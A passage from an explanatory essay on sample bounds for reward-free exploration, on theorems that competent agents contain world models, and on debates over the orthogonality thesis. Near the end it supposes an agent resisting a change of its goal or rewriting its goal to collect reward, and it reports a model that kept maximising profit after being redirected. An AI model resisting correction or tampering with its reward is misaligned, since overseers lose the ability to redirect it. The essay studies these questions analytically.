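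Now suppose the user looks at the counts first and rewards exactly the rooms whose counts are too high. The errors no longer cancel, and the total is wrong by about 0.013, 25 times as much as before. Errors shrink with the square root of the number of tries, so the robot would need about 640 times as many tries to get back to 0.0005. In general, preparing for the worst possible choice of rewards multiplies the number of tries by roughly S.

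This is also why Li and colleagues require the reward functions on their list to be independent of the robot's records. Serving fifty goals takes little extra data if users choose them for reasons unrelated to those records, but not if someone chooses them to exploit the robot's mistakes.

Counting the reward functions leads to the same result. Even if each state's reward can only be 0 or 1, S states allow 2^S reward functions. The natural logarithm of that number is S · log 2, or about 693 for 1,000 states. When log N grows in proportion to S, the bound for N tasks grows with S²A instead of SA.

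If rewards can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many reward functions, but an agent doesn't need a separate policy for each. Zhang and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into M small intervals for each combination of step, state and action. Two reward functions that fall into the same intervals everywhere are so similar that a good policy for one is also good for the other. So the agent needs policies for at most M^(HSA) functions, and the logarithm of that number is HSA · log M. This argument gives a bound of about S²A²H⁶/ε², which is AH times as large as the bound in the table. Zhang and colleagues think their bound is looser because the argument is so simple.

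These calculations explain why one method needs about S² episodes. To prove that every method does, Jin and colleagues designed a world that is hard to prepare for. In it, the robot can go to any of n rooms, and from there each action leads to one of 2n final rooms with nearly equal probabilities. A reward function can reward the robot for visiting one of the first rooms and then give different rewards in the final rooms. To be ready for every such function, the robot has to know how likely each action is to lead from each first room to each final room. The number of rooms in both groups grows with S, so the robot has to learn roughly S × S × A probabilities.

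The proof uses exponentially many reward functions, so it doesn't apply to a short list. The factor of log N in the lower bound for N tasks arises instead because the agent also has to estimate N reward functions. Zhang and colleagues assume that it sees only the rewards for the moves it recorded, never a formula for the reward. They left open whether an agent that receives the formulas could avoid this factor.

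### Exploring without a reward

Jin and colleagues' method explores by learning to reach each state. For each combination of state and step, it defines a reward function that rewards only being in that state at that step, and learns policies that get there as often as possible. It then runs policies picked at random from this collection and counts which states follow each action in each state. These counts give a table of estimated probabilities, which an ordinary planning algorithm can use with any reward function.

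Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, UCBZero, gives the agent a bonus for each action that shrinks as the agent repeats it, so the agent keeps returning to the parts of the world it knows least. For a single task, the bound on the number of episodes is the same as for a similar algorithm that sees the rewards while it explores. Ignoring the reward during exploration therefore doesn't have to slow learning. Similarly, Andrychowicz and colleagues' robot arm learned to reach one target faster when it practised on many.

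These guarantees don't ensure success at every goal, because ε limits the absolute loss. Suppose that reaching a certain room earns one point, and the best policy gets there in one episode out of 1,000. With ε = 0.01, a robot that never reaches the room is good enough, since it loses only 0.001 points. Jin and colleagues rely on this to ignore states that are almost impossible to reach. Under the relative measure that Richens and colleagues use, the same robot would have a failure rate of 1. An agent can therefore be within ε of optimal on every reward function and still fail the competence test on difficult goals.

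The bounds also assume that the agent learns about each state separately. A humanoid can't do this because its joints can take infinitely many positions, so it has to use similarities between states. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites a bound for worlds with a particular linear structure that grows with d³H⁶/ε², where d is the number of features that describe the world. If 20 features were enough to describe a building with a million states, d³ would be 8,000, whereas S² would be a trillion. The amount of experience needed to prepare for every reward function therefore depends heavily on how much structure the world has and how much of it the agent can use.

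### Working out what an agent knows from its choices

Jin and colleagues' agent has an explicit *world model*, a table of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Many of the policies in earlier sections turn observations and goals directly into actions without such a table. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent with such a policy is competent at enough multi-step goals, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the table.

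Their goals consist of subgoals that the agent must satisfy now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can be a single sequence of subgoals or several alternative sequences joined by "or". Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

To see how choices can reveal probabilities, suppose a door opens on 70% of attempts. A robot can meet its goal in two ways: it can raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in ten tries, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times in ten tries. The arm has no effect on the door and only shows which alternative the robot has chosen.

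If k is 6, the door has a 35% chance of opening at most six times and a 65% chance of opening more often, so the best choice is the right arm. If k is 7, the chances are 62% and 38%, so the best choice is the left arm. An observer who sees the robot switch arms at 7 can infer that the door opens about 7 times out of 10. More attempts would give a more precise estimate, and the observer can use similar goals to estimate the probabilities for other actions and states.

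If the robot's failure rate δ is 0.3, it only has to achieve 70% of the best possible chance of success. Choosing the wrong arm would give it 54% of the best chance when k is 6 and 62% when k is 7, so it still has to choose correctly.

In general, if P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a transition with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and 0.024 for goals of depth 1,001. Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. With a failure rate of 0.9 and goals of depth 1,001, the error is at most 0.071, close to the first agent's bound at depth 101.

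The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the complete state and always act the same way in the same situation. The failure rate must also hold for every goal up to depth n, although estimating one probability takes only n suitable goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or choose partly at random. For these partly random agents, the proof requires a failure rate below 0.5 and gives less precise estimates. The paper also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough to reveal a model.

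### What an agent doesn't have to learn

An agent can be competent in this sense and still have a poor model of rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of about 0.005, or five times the probability.

Short-sighted agents are a more important exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent whose goals must be satisfied on the next step doesn't need a world model, even to act perfectly. If two actions are equally likely to open a door, both are optimal for the goal of opening it, whether they work 1% or 99% of the time. An observer therefore can't infer that probability from the robot's choice. For the goal with ten attempts, the best choice does depend on how often the door opens.

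Several systems in earlier sections failed completely at some goals, so their failure rate is 1 and the bound is useless for them. Richens and colleagues tested whether their method still works in such cases. They trained agents on records of random movement in a simulated world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals on average. Good average performance was enough in this small world, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be enough elsewhere.

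The theorem shows that the policy "contains" a world model only in the sense that the information is in it, not that the agent uses that information to plan. A huge table listing the correct action for every goal and situation would also contain a world model in this sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that some researchers use the term this broadly, and that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

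Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of long tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. This further supports the link between generality and the difficulty of training. The exploration results show that a sufficiently accurate model is enough for every reward function, and this theorem shows that an agent must learn one to become competent at many long goals.

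Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with earlier work to argue that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. For example, a self-driving taxi may learn that the lights on two streets always change together, and use this to plan a route to any destination. It doesn't need to know whether one light controls the other unless someone disconnects one of them.

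### Millidge and Byrnes on the cost of orthogonality

In *orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that the ability to switch goals makes an agent less efficient. A planner with a replaceable reward function has to predict and compare the results of its actions at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Developers can avoid this by training a policy that stores the results of planning for one goal. Such a policy can also discard knowledge that its goal doesn't need, but it can't recover that knowledge if it is later given another goal. A fully flexible agent has to keep any information that might matter for some goal, and it can't rely on shortcuts that work for only one.

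Millidge therefore thinks we should neither expect full flexibility by default nor treat it as the ideal. He describes a trade-off in which designs give up different amounts of flexibility for efficiency. How steep this trade-off is could determine whether the future has one very general AI system, several of them, or many specialists.

The humanoid experiments support the point about computation, because Tirinzoni and colleagues' planner was far slower than the shared controller. But the shared controller was also somewhat flexible, and it scored far below the specialists on some rewards.

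The exploration bounds suggest that as an agent prepares for more goals, the exploration it needs grows slowly at first and very steeply as it nears covering every goal. In the building with 1,000 states, preparing for 50 tasks takes only a little more exploration than preparing for one, but preparing for every reward function takes about 1,000 times as much. These figures count only episodes of exploration, so they don't measure the memory and computation that concern Millidge most. Sharing one policy across tasks can even improve performance. SIMA 1, for example, did better than versions trained on a single game.

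Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Millidge's argument has little to do with the orthogonality thesis. He reads the thesis as the claim that agents with all these combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. On this reading, the agents don't need to be copies of one program with different entries in a small file labelled "goals", or to have anything else in common.

Byrnes agrees with most of Millidge's argument apart from the name. If two agents have the same amount of computation, he expects one whose goal involves metallurgy to learn more about metals and one whose goal involves prime numbers to learn more about primes. Swapping their goals wouldn't swap their knowledge, so the metallurgy agent would start at a disadvantage if it suddenly had to find primes.

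Other statements of the thesis support Byrnes's reading. Armstrong says he isn't trying to show that intelligence and final goals can "vary freely" as an agent changes, only that such agents can exist. Jessica Taylor finds Bostrom's phrase "could in principle" ambiguous, because an agent may exist mathematically for every combination even if some combinations are much more natural and likely than others. Millidge's argument could affect which combinations are likely without affecting which are possible.

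The stronger form of the thesis, which Yudkowsky states in *Orthogonality Thesis*, doesn't require that an agent can switch goals easily either. It concerns an agent that pursues a single goal, whereas Millidge asks how hard it is for one agent to be ready to pursue many.

The bound for one known reward function even fits the stronger form fairly well. About SAH²/ε² episodes are enough for any reward function, so in these simple worlds the upper limit on episodes is the same for a pointless goal as for a sensible one. That limit is for worst-case exploration and lets the policy fall short of the best possible return by an absolute amount ε, so it doesn't show that every goal is equally easy to achieve.

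The two researchers are therefore mostly answering different questions. Evidence that switching goals takes a lot of resources counts against the expectation that any capable agent will be easy to redirect, but not against the claim that somebody could build a different capable agent for each goal.

### Narrow objectives and general ability

*The orthogonality question is an engineering question* proposes asking whether developers could realistically create a general intelligence with a given goal, because developers need to know more than whether one is possible. Experiments can provide evidence about this version of the question. The essay argues that the evidence so far points to "no", because systems with narrow training objectives have developed narrow abilities. For example, protein-folding models only fold proteins, and chess engines don't represent anything outside the board.

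On this account, a narrow objective gives a system too little to learn from. The essay says each failure is usually weak evidence, and allows that an enormous amount of computation might change the result. It also says that language models generalise further than other systems but perform poorly with images and in physical environments. That example is out of date, because developers have since adapted language models to play games and control robots. But they did this using images, gameplay and robot recordings, so these systems don't show that predicting text is enough by itself.

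The chess example is weak evidence about goals because it combines a narrow goal with a narrow world. A chess engine never observes the weather, so it couldn't learn about the weather whatever its goal was. A better experiment would put agents in the same varied world, train some on one goal and others on many, and compare what they had learned.

The theorems give some reason to expect a difference. An agent with one known reward function needs to explore much less than an agent that must be ready for every reward function, so it can succeed without an accurate model of everything. An agent with only short-sighted goals may not need a world model. But the size of the difference depends on the goal. Making as many paperclips as possible could require knowledge of mining, finance and people, while keeping one room at a steady temperature could require very little.

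Developers can also separate the source of an agent's abilities from its goal by training it on many goals or a wide range of text and then giving it a narrow goal. The failures of protein-folding models and chess engines provide little evidence about this approach. Developers commonly build language model agents this way, and a user can then use one sentence to assign the goal of designing a better paperclip. This answers the engineering question only if a goal given in a sentence counts as the agent's own.

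### Whether a new request changes a final goal

A critic may deny that it does, arguing that a goal-conditioned policy has one fixed objective, which is to do what its input specifies.

This description is mathematically correct. Let x = (s, g) be a combined state that includes both the ordinary state and the goal, and let

R(x) = r_g(s)

be a single reward function for these combined states. For the taxi, x includes a slip of paper with the destination written on it, and R pays one point for arriving at the place on the slip. The value function V(s, g) then becomes an ordinary value function V(x). The goal distribution p(g) becomes the probability of starting with each slip, and the training average J becomes the expected reward of an agent with one objective. A new destination is a change in the taxi's situation, like a light turning red.

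However, this description obscures the useful fact that changing the slip doesn't change the streets. With 1,000 states and 50 destinations, the taxi has 50,000 combined states. An agent that learned about each of them separately would need about 50 times as much exploration as it would for one destination. The much smaller bound for N tasks relies on the streets staying the same. Treating goals separately from the rest of the world therefore greatly reduces how much the agent has to learn, even if the policy has only one objective.

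The same method can turn almost any change of goal into a fixed objective. Suppose someone wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. You could describe this as one permanent goal, with only the time changing. As long as a change of goal has a cause, you can include the cause in the state. So being able to describe a policy as having one objective doesn't show that the supplied goals aren't final.

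Situations in which the two descriptions predict different behaviour are more informative. If someone replaces the taxi's slip for the hospital with one for the airport, a taxi that only wants to follow its slip should drive to the airport, while one that wants to reach the hospital for its own sake should keep going or try to prevent the replacement. If the taxi could write on the slip, the first might enter its current location and collect the point at once, but the second would gain nothing from this. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between these agents if the slip stays the same throughout each episode and the taxi can't alter it.

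Experiments that change an agent's goal partway through come closest to such a test. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal from profit to lower emissions, the GPT and Gemini models switched, as the critic would expect. Qwen3-235B kept maximising profits. It may have adopted profit as a final goal, but it may also have missed the change or just continued its earlier pattern. It is similarly unclear why some robots finish their original task after a new instruction, since a policy that repeats familiar movements would also do this.

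The critic's description doesn't fit every system well, either. The maze network sometimes headed for the corner instead of the cheese, so a policy may not learn the objective its developers used in training. Language models also have tendencies that don't come from the current request, such as the refusals and uneven persistence in the Bitcoin experiment. If these models have a fixed objective, it must include more than doing what the input says.

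Still, the objection limits what goal-conditioned policies can show about the orthogonality thesis. If a new request changes only an instrumental goal, success on many requests shows that one set of skills can serve many ends. This supports the first step of the argument about the person paid to make titanium cubes, but not the further step that a mind could make them for their own sake. Training otherwise similar agents with different fixed objectives and comparing their abilities would give more direct evidence. The video-game agents Dung cites are examples of this, although they are much less general than the agents the thesis is about.
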